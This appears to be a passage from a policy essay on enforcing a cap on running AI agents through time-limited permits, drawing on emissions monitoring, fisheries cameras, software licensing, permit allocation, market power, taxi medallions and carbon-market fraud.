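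The length of a permit determines how quickly a lower cap takes effect. Vehicle owners in Singapore took 70,934 vehicles off the road in the year to March 2026, about 7 percent of the total. Even if the government had issued no new certificates, the number of vehicles would have fallen by only that much. Permits for agents would have to be much shorter than Singapore's certificates, perhaps three months, because agents improve quickly.

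Companies that buy chips to last five years will want more certainty than a three-month permit offers. The government could give them a long-term share of the cap, just as catch-share programs give fishers a share of the total allowed catch. The insurance company with 250 permits would hold 0.025 percent of the cap, and if the cap fell from 1 million to 900,000, the company could run 225 agents.

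## Counting running agents and checking their permits

The insurance company has little reason to stop at 225 agents unless someone else can count them. Regulators of air pollution and fishing have faced this problem for decades. They get good figures for some things, such as gas leaving a chimney, and poor ones for others, such as fish that crews throw back at sea.

### Smokestacks and fuel bills

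Most large power plants in the United States have had continuous monitors in their smokestacks since the 1990s. One instrument measures the concentration of a gas such as sulphur dioxide, another measures the flow of exhaust, and multiplying the two gives the amount emitted. Each plant records its emissions hourly and reports them to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. Its staff check the instruments daily against a gas of known concentration.

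The agency fills gaps in a plant's record with high estimates, because otherwise a plant would save money if its monitor broke down on the dirtiest days. A short gap in a good record gets roughly the average of the hours around it. Long or frequent gaps get much higher figures, up to the most the plant could emit. A regulator of agents could similarly treat any hour missing from a company's log as if the company had run its highest number of agents from the past month.

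Even a continuous monitor is installed on the plant's own property. After China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits in 2014, monitors at plants in the most strictly regulated regions recorded large drops in the gas that satellite measurements did not confirm.

Most companies in the European Union's carbon market calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. A plant that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal, at 25 gigajoules per tonne and 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, reports 237,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An accredited verifier then checks the report against fuel invoices and meter readings. The calculation works because nearly all the carbon in the fuel ends up in the air. There is no such fixed ratio between agents and chips, since the number of agents per H200 chip can vary by a factor of almost 80.

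The company also chooses and pays its verifier. Economists studied this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above the limit. In a trial, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some readings rechecked. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

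### The dispute over New Zealand's catch

Fisheries regulators can weigh the fish that boats bring to port, but they depend mostly on the crew's logbook for what goes back into the sea. A quota gives crews a reason to leave discarded fish out of the logbook. They earn more if they dump small or damaged fish and fill the quota with better ones.

In *Reconstruction of marine fisheries catches for New Zealand (1950-2010)*, Simmons and colleagues (2016) estimated how much catch was missing from official records. They added unreported landings, dumped fish and recreational catches to the official figures, using government documents, earlier research and information from people in the industry. The estimated total was 38.1 million tonnes, about 2.7 times the 14 million that New Zealand had reported to the United Nations. New Zealand introduced fishing quotas in 1986, partly to improve reporting,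 but the ratio for the years since then was still 2.1.

The Ministry for Primary Industries, in *How many fish in the sea is the proper measure* (2016), accepted that misreporting happens but thought the report greatly overstated it. It objected that many conclusions rested on interviewees' memories and that the report seemed to apply negative accounts to all circumstances. It also pointed out that the United Nations does not let countries include estimates of misreported catch.

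According to Science Media Centre's *NZ Fisheries catch under-reported*, government observers on offshore boats found that crews discarded 6.6 percent of the catch between 1991 and 2013, while the reconstruction assumed at least 20 to 50 percent. The true catch is 1.07 times the landings if crews discard 6.6 percent, and double the landings if they discard half. But the observers covered only 20 to 25 percent of offshore fishing, and their figure is not adjusted for crews who behave differently when watched.

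Matthew Dunn, a fisheries scientist who commented on the report, said everybody in the business knows that crews dump fish, but he expected the 2.7 ratio to be very uncertain. He thought under-reporting had been much worse in the 1980s. The critics' doubts about the exact ratio are reasonable, because nobody can now measure how much fish crews dumped thirty years ago.

### Boats with and without cameras

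Comparing logbooks with independent records gives better evidence. In *Patterns of Dolphin Bycatch in a North-Western Australian Trawl Fishery*, observers recorded accidental dolphin catches at more than twice the rate that skippers reported in their logbooks. However, observers are expensive, and estimates of discarded catch often come from observers who see less than 1 percent of fishing, according to van Helmond, Mortensen and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic monitoring in fisheries*.

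Cameras can cover far more boats. Australia installed them in several fisheries in July 2015 and had reviewers check about 10 percent of each boat's hauls against its logbook. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared the next two years of logbooks with the previous six, using only boats that fished in all eight years. The table shows what crews in the eastern tuna fishery reported per million hooks.

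| Reported in logbooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19,300 | 19,700 |
| Target fish discarded | 700 | 1,370 |
| Encounters with turtles | 2 | 12 |
| Encounters with seabirds | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Emery and colleagues did not assign cameras at random, and some of the increase could have come from changes at sea, such as more turtles in the area. But crews' reports of the fish they kept, which officials already checked in port, hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that crews had been accurate about what somebody would check and careless or dishonest about the rest.

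New Zealand later had a similar experience. In the first months after cameras arrived on boats, reported dolphin captures rose sevenfold and reported discards rose 46 percent (RNZ, *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced*, 2024). By April 2025 crews were still reporting 6.1 times as many dolphins as before (Otago Daily Times, *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*), so the increase was more than a brief reaction to the cameras.

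People still have to review the camera footage. Van Helmond and colleagues report that in one Scottish trial, reviewers took three months to identify everything a trawler had discarded in a week. Most programmes that monitor a trawler's catch therefore check a random 10 to 20 percent of the footage. Equipment also fails, and in one trial dirty lenses and other obstructions spoiled up to 48 percent of the data. Ulrich, Olesen and colleagues (2015) report in *Discarding of cod in the Danish Fully Documented Fisheries trials* that Danish trials improved the reporting of discarded cod but left the quantities uncertain.

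AI agents are hard to count once they have stopped running. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, FBI agents visit the householder three months after the internet upgrade because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then, some of the AI agents involved no longer exist. A regulator would therefore need records made while the agents were running.

Inspectors could then rely largely on random checks, as reviewers of camera footage do. Suppose they check a tenth of all running agents. If a deployer runs one agent without a permit, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If the deployer runs 50, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. This calculation assumes that inspectors can sample from a complete list of running agents, and getting that list is the main difficulty.

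### How a permit check would work

One way to build the list is to require every agent to request a permit before it starts. Suppose the insurance company holds 250 permits and leases another 30. A government licence server, a computer that tracks permits, could handle each of the company's agents as follows.

1. The company's software asks to start an agent. It gives the company's account and a new random number that identifies the agent.
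2. The licence server counts the permits the company is already using. If there are 279, it grants the request. If there are 280, it refuses.
3. The server sends back a permit containing the agent's number, an expiry time ten minutes away and a digital signature. Only the server can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and changing a single character of the permit makes it invalid.
4. The software checks the permit and starts the agent.
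5. Shortly before the permit expires, the software asks for a new one. It repeats this for as long as the agent runs.
6. When the agent stops, the software returns the permit, and another agent can use it.

If a machine crashes without returning its permits, the time limit makes them expire within ten minutes. Without the limit, those permits would stay assigned to agents that no longer existed, and the company would gradually have fewer to use.

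The volume of requests would be manageable. A million agents that each renew every ten minutes send about 1,700 requests a second, fewer than the large card networks handle. An outage would be a bigger problem. If the licence server failed, every agent in the country would have to stop within ten minutes, including those in hospitals. Permits that lasted a day would survive most outages, but when an agent crashed, its permit could be unavailable to other agents for up to a day. The government could instead run several servers and give each its own share of a company's permits, because servers that drew on the same balance without coordinating could issue the last permit twice.

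### Floating software licences

Engineering companies have used a similar system since the late 1980s. A firm with 100 engineers might buy 20 floating licences for an expensive design program. When any of the engineers opens the program, it requests one of the 20 licences from a server in the office. If all 20 are in use, the engineer has to wait until a colleague closes the program. If a computer crashes, the server takes its licence back after a set time.

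These systems are cheap to run, and they count concurrent use exactly if every copy of the program requests a licence. They also record how often the firm reached its limit, which helps the firm decide how many licences to buy.

Licence checks are weak because the program and usually the licence server run on the customer's machines, where the customer can change the software, including the part that asks for a licence. Software vendors accept this because most customers are businesses that don't want to break a contract, and vendors can audit those they suspect.

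Agents are harder to control this way. Model weights are only data, so the serving software has to request the permit. Much of this software is open source, and anyone can edit it. A deployer running an open-weight model on its own chips could remove the request, so compliance would be voluntary. The check is more reliable if it happens somewhere the deployer doesn't control.

### Four places to count

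Suppose 150 of the insurance company's 280 agents use a model hosted on the model provider's servers. Another 100 run an open-weight model on two GB300 chips rented from a cloud company, and the last 30 run on a chip in the insurer's office. Ninety of the 280 contact outside websites or banks.

| Place | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 150 sessions | The 130 agents on an open-weight model |
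| Cloud company | Two chips in constant use | How many agents the chips run, and all the agents elsewhere |
| The chips the company rents or owns | Three genuine chips, all busy | How many agents share each chip |
| Websites and banks | 90 agents | The 190 that work only on internal files |

Adding these figures would count some agents twice, because some of the 90 agents that visit websites are also among the provider's 150. If each agent had one permit number and showed it everywhere, a regulator could match the records and remove the duplicates.

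### Counting at the model provider

A model provider is in the best position to count agents that use its servers. It generates every token, knows which account pays, and can refuse a request that lacks a valid permit. The deployer has no access to the provider's software.

The provider may still need help telling agents apart. Many services treat each request separately, and the agent's software resends the conversation so far with every new request. The provider can often work out which requests belong together because they begin with the same text, but so do requests from a thousand agents with the same instructions. Requiring a session number with every request would solve this, and it would be a small change because providers already attach an account to each request. Providers had little need to count sessions in 2025 and 2026 because they charged mainly by the token.

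Providers also run large numbers of agents for their own research and programming. Because the provider both deploys and counts these agents, an outside inspector would have to compare its figures with something it can't easily change, such as its electricity use. In the June benchmark, GB300 chips ran 61,400 agents per megawatt. A provider that reported 20,000 agents while its chips drew a full megawatt would have to explain what else the chips were doing. They might legitimately have been training models, so this comparison can reveal a suspicious figure but can't prove that it is false.

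### Cloud companies and their customers

Cloud companies bill by chip-hour, so they have precise records of who rented how many chips and for how long, but they don't normally know what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. The type of chips, how they are connected and how long they are used can still suggest whether a customer is training a model or running one.

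Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. A cloud company would verify a customer's identity and ultimate ownership, ask what the computing is for, and report high-risk customers to the government. The rules would apply only above a threshold, at first about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. Their proposal does not cover inference.

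That threshold would be far too high for counting agents. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. About 250 GB300 chips running at full speed would take a year to perform that many, and the same chips could run more than 14,000 agents at the June benchmark's rate. To support a cap on agents, the rules would have to cover even customers who rent a single chip.

This could be expensive, judging by banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split their payments into smaller ones to avoid these reports, and Congress then made that a crime. Splitting agents across several accounts would achieve less under a cap, because even the smallest user would need a permit for every agent. If the law exempted small users,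 splitting would matter again, and cloud companies would have to recognise when several accounts belong to one customer. They could compare their records, although US competition law may restrict sharing between rivals.

Shell companies are a related difficulty. In January 2024 the US Treasury began requiring companies to name their real owners, but in March 2025 it dropped the requirement for companies formed in the United States. The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 to require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

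Under a cap on agents, know-your-customer rules would mainly identify who should hold the permits, so counting the running agents would require another method.

### Checks built into chips

Every agent's model runs on a chip, including open-weight models in a company's own building, so counting at the chip would miss the fewest agents. But current chips cannot identify agents. They multiply numbers for a whole batch of sessions at a time, and only the serving software tracks which numbers belong to which session.

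Recent chips can prove what they are running. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors do this through a feature called attestation. When the system starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of its own low-level software and settings and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who receives the signed fingerprint can compare it with a list of approved ones. Some server processors can do the same for the programs they run.

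This could make up for the main weakness of floating licences. A regulator could approve serving software that counts sessions accurately and requests permits, and the licence server could issue permits to a machine only after verifying that it is running that software. The deployer would own the machine but could not change the counting code without changing the software's fingerprint.

The arrangement has practical problems. Developers update serving software constantly, so the regulator would have to approve each version or delay improvements that make agents cheaper. In 2025, academic researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could defeat the safeguards in some current processors. Refusing a machine a permit also wouldn't stop it from working unless its chip required one, and today's AI chips don't.

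Governments have focused more on where chips are than on how many agents they run. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built optional software for this. The method relies on the speed of light. A signal can travel at most 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server's message within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Location checks could help a regulator keep a register of chips and find those that have left the country, but they would not show how many agents each chip runs.

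### Services that agents contact, and registries

Websites, banks and government offices could also ask agents for permits. They would encounter agents wherever the model runs, including on a private machine. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register of agents that works partly this way. Anyone who deals with an agent would have a legal duty to check that it is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the government could cancel its registration, and others would stop doing business with it.

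Hadfield compares this with the registration of companies, which lets people sue a business without tracking down its shareholders. When she wrote in early 2026, the United States had no AI-specific registration system, while China had one for algorithms and chatbots. Arbel and colleagues, who propose a registry of AI-run companies, expect voluntary registration to fall short and want the law to require it.

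A register of agents doesn't show how many are running, because an agent might register once and run for years, or run as a thousand instances under a single entry. To enforce a cap, services would have to check each agent's ten-minute permit as well as its registration. If a bank, for example, asks the licence server about each permit, it learns at once when the government has cancelled one, but the server also learns which agent is visiting which bank. The bank could instead check only the signature and expiry time, which doesn't involve the server, but it may then accept a cancelled permit for up to ten minutes. For most purposes, that delay seems acceptable in order to keep the visits private.

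Parts of the technology already exist. In 2025 Cloudflare and other companies began using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, under which an automated visitor signs its requests to a website. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature identifies the company that operates the agent but not the instance or its owner, so a website can't tell how many agents one customer is running.

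Services also have no reliable way to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. Some agents use an ordinary web browser and look much like a human visitor. Websites could demand proof from every visitor, but making people prove they are human would inconvenience far more people than the cap itself.

### What the government would learn

A licence server would collect a detailed record of how people use AI. If sessions last 20 minutes on average, a million agents running at any time would produce 72 million starts a day, each linked to an account. Even if the record left out the task, the timing alone could reveal a lot. It would be easy to notice a law firm that suddenly ran 500 agents the week before a merger, or a newspaper that did so before publishing an investigation.

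Fishers raised similar objections to cameras. The head of the seafood company Sanford told RNZ there was no full justification for "a state surveillance system" in the crew's workplace, and Fisheries New Zealand's *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996* records concerns about commercial secrets as well as privacy. The government made a limited concession in rules that the Ministry for Primary Industries (2025) announced. Cameras may be off at anchor, but must record while a boat is fishing, sorting its catch or travelling to and from fishing grounds. An earlier proposal would also have let crews turn them off on the way to and from port, which a conservation group warned would create blind spots.

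Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, let a licence server count permits without tracking them. The deployer disguises a permit's number before sending it to the server, which signs the disguised number. When the deployer removes the disguise, the signature is still valid for the original number, which the server never received. The server's operator can tell that the newspaper is using 500 permits but can't tell which agents they belong to or follow those agents around the internet.

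Blind-signed permits make it harder to hold owners accountable. If an agent with one empties somebody's bank account, the permit alone doesn't show who deployed the agent. A separate body could keep a record of who owns each permit and release it only under a court order. That would protect people from routine monitoring, but only as long as the government respected the arrangement.

Enforcing the cap on privately owned machines would be the most intrusive, because it would require approved software or inspections in offices and homes. The government could exempt each household's first agent and accept the undercount. If 5 million households each ran an exempt agent for an hour a day, an average of about 208,000 uncounted agents would be running at any moment, or about a fifth of the cap. In the evening, when most people are at home, the number could be several times higher.

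## Allocating permits and letting them trade

The government of the hypothetical country could direct the value of the 1 million permits to AI companies, their customers or the public by choosing who receives them first. If the permits then trade in a competitive market, the government's choice determines who gets the money but not which agents run. If one firm is large enough to move the price, the choice also affects which agents run. This is a serious possibility in AI because a few companies supply most agents.

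### Who could receive the permits

Giving the permits to model developers would be easiest, because there are few of them and many agents already run on their servers. But a developer could refuse to lease permits to customers who preferred a rival's model, and companies running open-weight models on their own chips would have to request permits from developers whose services they had chosen not to use. Cloud companies are also few and would care less about which model a customer used, but they don't deal with deployers who use their own chips.

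Deployers know best what their agents are worth. However, there could be millions of deployers, and the government would have to find them all and decide how many permits each deserved.

Citizens could receive equal shares of the permits. In a country with 50 million adults, each would get the use of one permit for about a week a year, worth $14.60. Nearly everyone would lease it to a company through a broker. Growiec and colleagues, who discuss giving citizens shares in capital, warn that the effect on inequality would disappear if people could sell or accumulate those shares. Selling the permits and sharing out the revenue, as in Plan A's Citizen's Dividend, would be a simpler way to get the same money to the public.

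### Grandfathering, benchmarks, auctions and lotteries

Suppose two firms, A and B, run all the country's agents. Without a cap, A would run 700,000 and B 500,000. Under grandfathering, each gets permits for five sixths of its past number, or about 583,000 for A and 417,000 for B.

The government has to base each firm's share of permits on a period that is already over, or firms will run useless agents to increase their share. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fishery, the first quota went to people who had owned or leased boats that landed fish between 1988 and 1990, several years before the final rule of 1993, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*. Crew members who only worked on those boats got no quota.

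An output benchmark gives a firm permits in proportion to what it produces, such as the number of insurance claims it settles. A firm that grows gets more, as with the benchmarks Bornstein and Bedi propose for inference. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, explain that this subsidizes production. Suppose the government auctions half the permits and gives out the rest free in proportion to last year's output, so that an agent's work today earns half a permit for the same day next year. If the cap stays at 1 million, the permit price has to rise from 2 to 4 dollars. Firms then pay 4 dollars to run an agent and get 2 dollars back a year later, so the real cost is still about 2 dollars.

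In an auction, firms bid for permits and the government sells them at the price where demand equals the number on offer, which is 2 dollars in this example. The auction raises 730 million dollars a year, which the firms would keep if the permits were free. The government also does not have to judge who deserves a permit. Singapore auctions its vehicle certificates in this way.

A lottery is cheap to run and gives newcomers the same chance as everyone else, but it attracts people who only want to resell what they win. The United States used lotteries to award licences for mobile phone networks in the 1980s and received hundreds of thousands of applications. One group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod to a phone company for about 41 million dollars.

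### Why the first owner may not matter

The phone company ended up with the Cape Cod licence although it had not won the lottery. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved more generally that trading in a competitive market moves pollution permits to the firms that value them most, whoever had them first.

Let q be the number of agents a firm runs, with agents and permits both counted in hundreds of thousands. One more agent is worth 14 − 2q dollars a day to A and 10 − 2q to B. Each firm runs agents until the next one is worth no more than the permit price p, so A wants (14 − p)/2 permits and B wants (10 − p)/2. Together they want 12 − p. There are 1 million permits, so 12 − p = 10 and the price is 2 dollars a day. A uses 600,000 permits and B uses 400,000.

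The calculation does not depend on who starts with the permits. If each firm starts with 500,000, one more permit is worth 4 dollars to A and nothing to B, so B sells A 100,000 permits. The two firms together gain 200,000 dollars a day from the sale. If A starts with all 1 million, it sells 400,000 to B for 800,000 dollars a day.

Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property and think it explains much of cap-and-trade's political success. Legislators can use free permits to win support without weakening the cap or raising its overall cost. In 1990 the US Congress gave Ohio power companies, which burned high-sulphur coal, extra sulphur dioxide allowances and gained Ohio Senator John Glenn's support for the Clean Air Act amendments.

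Trading costs weaken the result, though often not by much. If trading costs 50 cents per permit, A ends up with 587,500 permits when it has to buy them and 612,500 when it starts with too many. Some firms don't trade at all. Hahn and Stavins cite a study of 87 American oil refineries that could trade credits for the lead in petrol, and a fifth of them never did. Larger companies had lower trading costs. In the early years of the sulphur market, some power companies kept their emissions within the allowances they had received instead of trading.

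### When one holder can move the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) analysed a market in which one firm is big enough to influence the price. Applied to AI permits, that firm would be a single large AI company, trading alongside thousands of small deployers who accept the market price.

If A starts with all 1 million permits, it can do better by selling only 250,000 of them instead of 400,000. This raises the price from 2 dollars to 5 dollars, so A receives 1.25 million dollars a day instead of 800,000. It uses 700,000 permits itself, enough for every agent that is worth running, and leaves 50,000 idle. If A starts with none, it limits its purchases to keep the price low. The small deployers can use only 500,000 of their million permits, so A buys the other 500,000 for almost nothing. It stops there because buying more would raise the price of every permit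 it buys.

| Permits A starts with | Daily price | Agents A runs | Agents small deployers run | Value lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 dollars |
| 600,000 | 2 dollars | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 3.33 dollars | 667,000 | 333,000 | 89,000 dollars |
| 1 million | 5 dollars | 700,000 | 250,000 | 425,000 dollars |

Nothing is lost in the second row because A already has the number of permits it wants and has no reason to trade. A government that knew this number could avoid the problem by giving A exactly 600,000 permits. But Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, points out that regulators rarely have this information, and that politics would keep them from acting on it if they did.

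A large buyer can also manipulate an auction. In one of Montero's examples, the large firm bids nothing and buys from the other bidders afterwards. If A does the same, and the small deployers bid only what permits are worth for their own agents, they get all 1 million permits at a price of zero, and A then buys the 500,000 they can't use. The government gets nothing instead of the 730 million dollars a year it expected. Speculators would probably bid too, so the real loss would be smaller.

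Montero's remedy is a rebate, after which each bidder pays only what its permits would have been worth to others. A then has no reason to bid less than its permits are worth, and it gets the efficient 600,000. But the rebate is hard to defend in public. Small deployers could have made little use of most of A's permits, so A would pay 100,000 dollars a day, or 17 cents per permit, while the small deployers would pay nearly 2 dollars per permit. A minimum auction price is cruder but easier to explain. With a minimum of 1 dollar, A would buy 550,000 permits, and the daily loss would fall from 200,000 to 50,000 dollars.

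Real permit markets have shown less manipulation than the theory might suggest. Four companies received 43 percent of the allowances in the American sulphur market between 1995 and 1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no sign of market power. The evidence from California's nitrogen oxide market is less clear. Power companies there seem to have used high permit prices to justify charging more for electricity.

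The sulphur market may be a poor guide to AI. Growiec and colleagues note that a handful of companies dominate the market for advanced models, because training is expensive and more copies of a finished model can quickly be run on any available chips. These companies could also withhold permits without losing much money. A power station without allowances stands idle, but an AI company can use its chips for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides between customers, research and other uses. Such a company could leave 50,000 permits unused and train its next model on the spare chips.

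A dominant firm might also buy permits just to keep them from competitors. Hahn and Stavins describe how this can raise rivals' costs. A start-up with a better model could still lose customers because it couldn't get enough permits to serve them.

### Windfall profits in the European power sector

In the first years of the EU's carbon market, power companies raised their prices as though they had paid for their free allowances. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, explain why. A coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If an allowance sells for 20 euros, producing that megawatt-hour uses up allowances worth 17 euros, so the company would rather sell the allowances than generate electricity at a price that didn't cover their value.

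Sijm and colleagues estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 percent of the allowances' value. They warned that the effect is hard to isolate because gas prices rose during the same months. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant later studied Spain with better data, including companies' hourly bids. Their *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* (NBER, 2014) found that more than 80 percent of the cost reached wholesale prices, and all of it did at times of high demand.

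Sijm and colleagues modeled Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands and estimated the profit from free allowances at 5.3 to 7.7 billion euros a year, with allowances at 20 euros. If the allowances had been auctioned in a competitive electricity market, companies would still have earned 1.7 to 5.9 billion euros more than before, because nuclear plants and other low-carbon producers benefit when coal plants set a higher price. Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their allowances.

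How much of the permit price a firm can pass on to customers depends on its competitors. European steelmakers compete with imports, but Carbon Market Watch's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* still puts the iron and steel industry's extra profits at 11.9 to 16.1 billion euros over those years. Airlines lost about 150 million euros because they had to buy more allowances than they received. The EU is now introducing a levy on the carbon in some imports. CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026) predicts that the levy will make it easier for European producers to raise prices, so those that keep their free allowances could make larger windfall profits.

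AI companies with free permits would probably behave like the power companies. If running one more agent meant giving up 2 dollars a day, customers would pay about 2 dollars more, and the company would keep the money. Competition from foreign agents that needed no permits would limit the increase.

### Quota ownership in Iceland and Alaska

Free permits can also change who stays in business. Iceland divided its main catches into quotas based on past fishing and made them fully tradable in 1991. The ten largest companies owned 24 percent of the total then. Today's ten largest own 57.7 percent, and the largest twenty own 76.8 percent, according to *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, by the Icelandic food research company Matís.

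Part of this was intended. There were too many boats for the available fish, and selling quota let the less efficient owners leave the industry. Edvardsson, Păstrăv and Benediktsson (2018), in *Mapping the geographical consolidation of fishing activities in Iceland*, report that the fleet shrank by 900 vessels, or 35 percent, in ten years. Better boats and processing equipment also favoured companies large enough to afford them.

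Small owners were less able to withstand bad years. *Icelandic fisheries* gives the example of a boat owner with 0.1 percent of the cod quota, who could catch 254 tons in 1987 but only 106 in 1994, after the regulator had repeatedly cut the total. Many small companies had to sell, and larger ones bought their shares. The quota often moved to another harbour when an owner sold, and some villages lost most of theirs. Villages with fewer than 500 people lost the most on average.

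A small deployer with a fixed share of the agent cap would be in a similar position. If the government cut the cap as steeply as Iceland cut its cod quota, the insurance company's 250 permits would shrink to about 104. A large AI company could spread the cut over many products.

Iceland's free grants also led to a legal dispute. The people who had fished in the early 1980s got their quota free and could sell or lease it even if they stopped fishing, while newcomers had to pay them for it. Two fishermen complained to the United Nations, and in 2007 its Human Rights Committee found that the system discriminated against them. *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications* (2008) records that the committee recommended compensation and a review of the system.

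Iceland limits each company to 12 percent of the main quota, but nine companies could still own all of it. The limit also excludes quota held by a firm in which the company owns less than 50 percent, so large companies have bought stakes in one another. A draft bill in 2025 would have counted two companies' quota together once one owned 20 percent of the other. It met heavy criticism and has not advanced.

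Alaska set much lower ownership limits for halibut, between 0.5 and 1.5 percent depending on the area. With a limit of 0.5 percent, a fishery has at least 200 owners. DiCosimo's *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* also describes restrictions on transfers between boats of different sizes. NOAA Fisheries reports that the programme allows very little leasing. New owners generally have to be on board when their fish are caught.

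EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* credits the low limits with keeping corporations from owning the fleet. EDF is an environmental group that campaigns for catch shares, but the limits make its conclusion plausible. Even with the limits, a twenty-year review, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* (2019), found that the programme created winners and losers, partly by generation. People who got quota for free in 1995 could later sell it to younger fishers at the market price.

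Alaska's rules would be hard to copy for AI agents. A single owner on board a halibut boat can make a living from a small share of the catch, but a company that serves millions of customers needs many permits.

### New York's taxi medallions

New York City has limited its yellow taxis since 1937. Each needs a medallion, a permit that lasts indefinitely and that its owner can sell or lease. There were about 13,600 medallions in 2014, roughly the same number as when the system began. Many owners leased theirs to drivers for around 100 dollars per 12-hour shift, which the driver had to pay no matter how few passengers they carried.

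A taxi medallion cost roughly 200,000 dollars in 2002 and more than 1 million by 2014, though drivers' incomes had hardly risen. Much of the increase came from lending, because banks and credit unions let drivers buy with little or no money down and pay only interest. Many borrowers could never have repaid their loans from fares and counted on refinancing as the price rose. The city had little reason to intervene because it made money from auctioning new medallions and taxing the sale of old ones.

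Uber began operating in New York in 2011. Its cars needed a different licence from the taxi medallion, and the city did not limit those licences until 2018, when about 80,000 cars were working for the apps. By then medallion prices had fallen below 200,000 dollars, and many owners still owed several times that amount. Hundreds went bankrupt. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans, and the largest lender cut many debts to 170,000 dollars.

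Permanent permits are vulnerable to this because their price depends on what buyers expect over many years. A permanent permit for one agent would earn 730 dollars a year at 2 dollars a day. If investors want a return of 5 percent and expect no growth, the permit is worth 730/0.05, or 14,600 dollars. If they expect its earnings to grow by 3 percent a year, it is worth 730/(0.05 − 0.03), or 36,500 dollars. If they then stop expecting growth, the price drops by 60 percent, although the permit still earns 2 dollars a day.

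Owners who had borrowed to buy permits would have a strong reason to oppose any increase in the cap. Three-month permits would avoid most of this problem, because each would cost about 180 dollars and nobody would need a large loan to buy one. If the government also sold long-term shares of the cap, it could forbid lenders from accepting them as collateral.

### Tax fraud and theft in Europe's carbon market

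Carbon allowances are easy to steal and resell because they exist only as entries in a database. In 2008 and 2009, criminals used them for a fraud that had previously involved goods such as mobile phones. A trader bought allowances free of value-added tax from another EU country, resold them at home with the tax included, and disappeared without paying it to the government. On a million allowances at 13 euros, a 20 percent tax came to 2.6 million euros, and the fraud could be repeated with the same allowances within hours.

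Europol estimated that governments lost about 5 billion euros to tax fraud in 18 months and that the fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading in some countries. France and Britain stopped it by removing the tax from allowances in 2009. Other countries made the buyer responsible for paying the tax, so sellers no longer collected money they could steal. A government could apply that rule to agent permits from the first day.

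In January 2011, thieves broke into accounts in several national registries, the databases that recorded who owned each allowance. They stole allowances worth roughly 30 million euros. One company lost 475,000 allowances from its account in the Czech registry, whose staff had just evacuated their building because of a bomb threat. The European Commission halted transfers throughout the EU, and some registries stayed closed for months. Honest buyers worried that they had bought stolen allowances and would have to give them back.

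The EU moved the accounts into a single registry and tightened security. Many transfers now need approval from a second person and take effect only after a delay of about a day, so the owner has time to notice a theft. Most companies can easily wait because they need allowances only once a year, but the delay would be too long for a deployer that needs 30 more permits the same afternoon.

The regulator could delay sales of three-month permits and long-term shares by a day but let leases of a few hours go through at once. A thief who leased out a stolen permit for an hour would get only a few cents. Sabotage would still be a risk, because an intruder who used up all 280 of the insurance company's permits would stop the company's own agents from starting.

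### Leasing permits by the hour

Many agents run for only a few minutes, so deployers would want to lease permits for much less than a day. *Efficiency in pollution control in the short and long runs* (Collinge and Oates, 1982) proposed renting emission permits, and rental would suit agents better than it suits factories.

Hourly prices would follow demand. If permits were free for eight hours at night, when few deployers need them, and cost 12.5 cents an hour for the other 16, a full day would cost 2 dollars. The insurance company that leases 30 permits for 60 dollars could lease them for only eight office hours and pay 30 dollars. A permit for an agent that ran for six minutes in the afternoon would cost 1.25 cents. Deployers would also have a reason to move less urgent work to the night, which would help if human supervisors worked in shifts.

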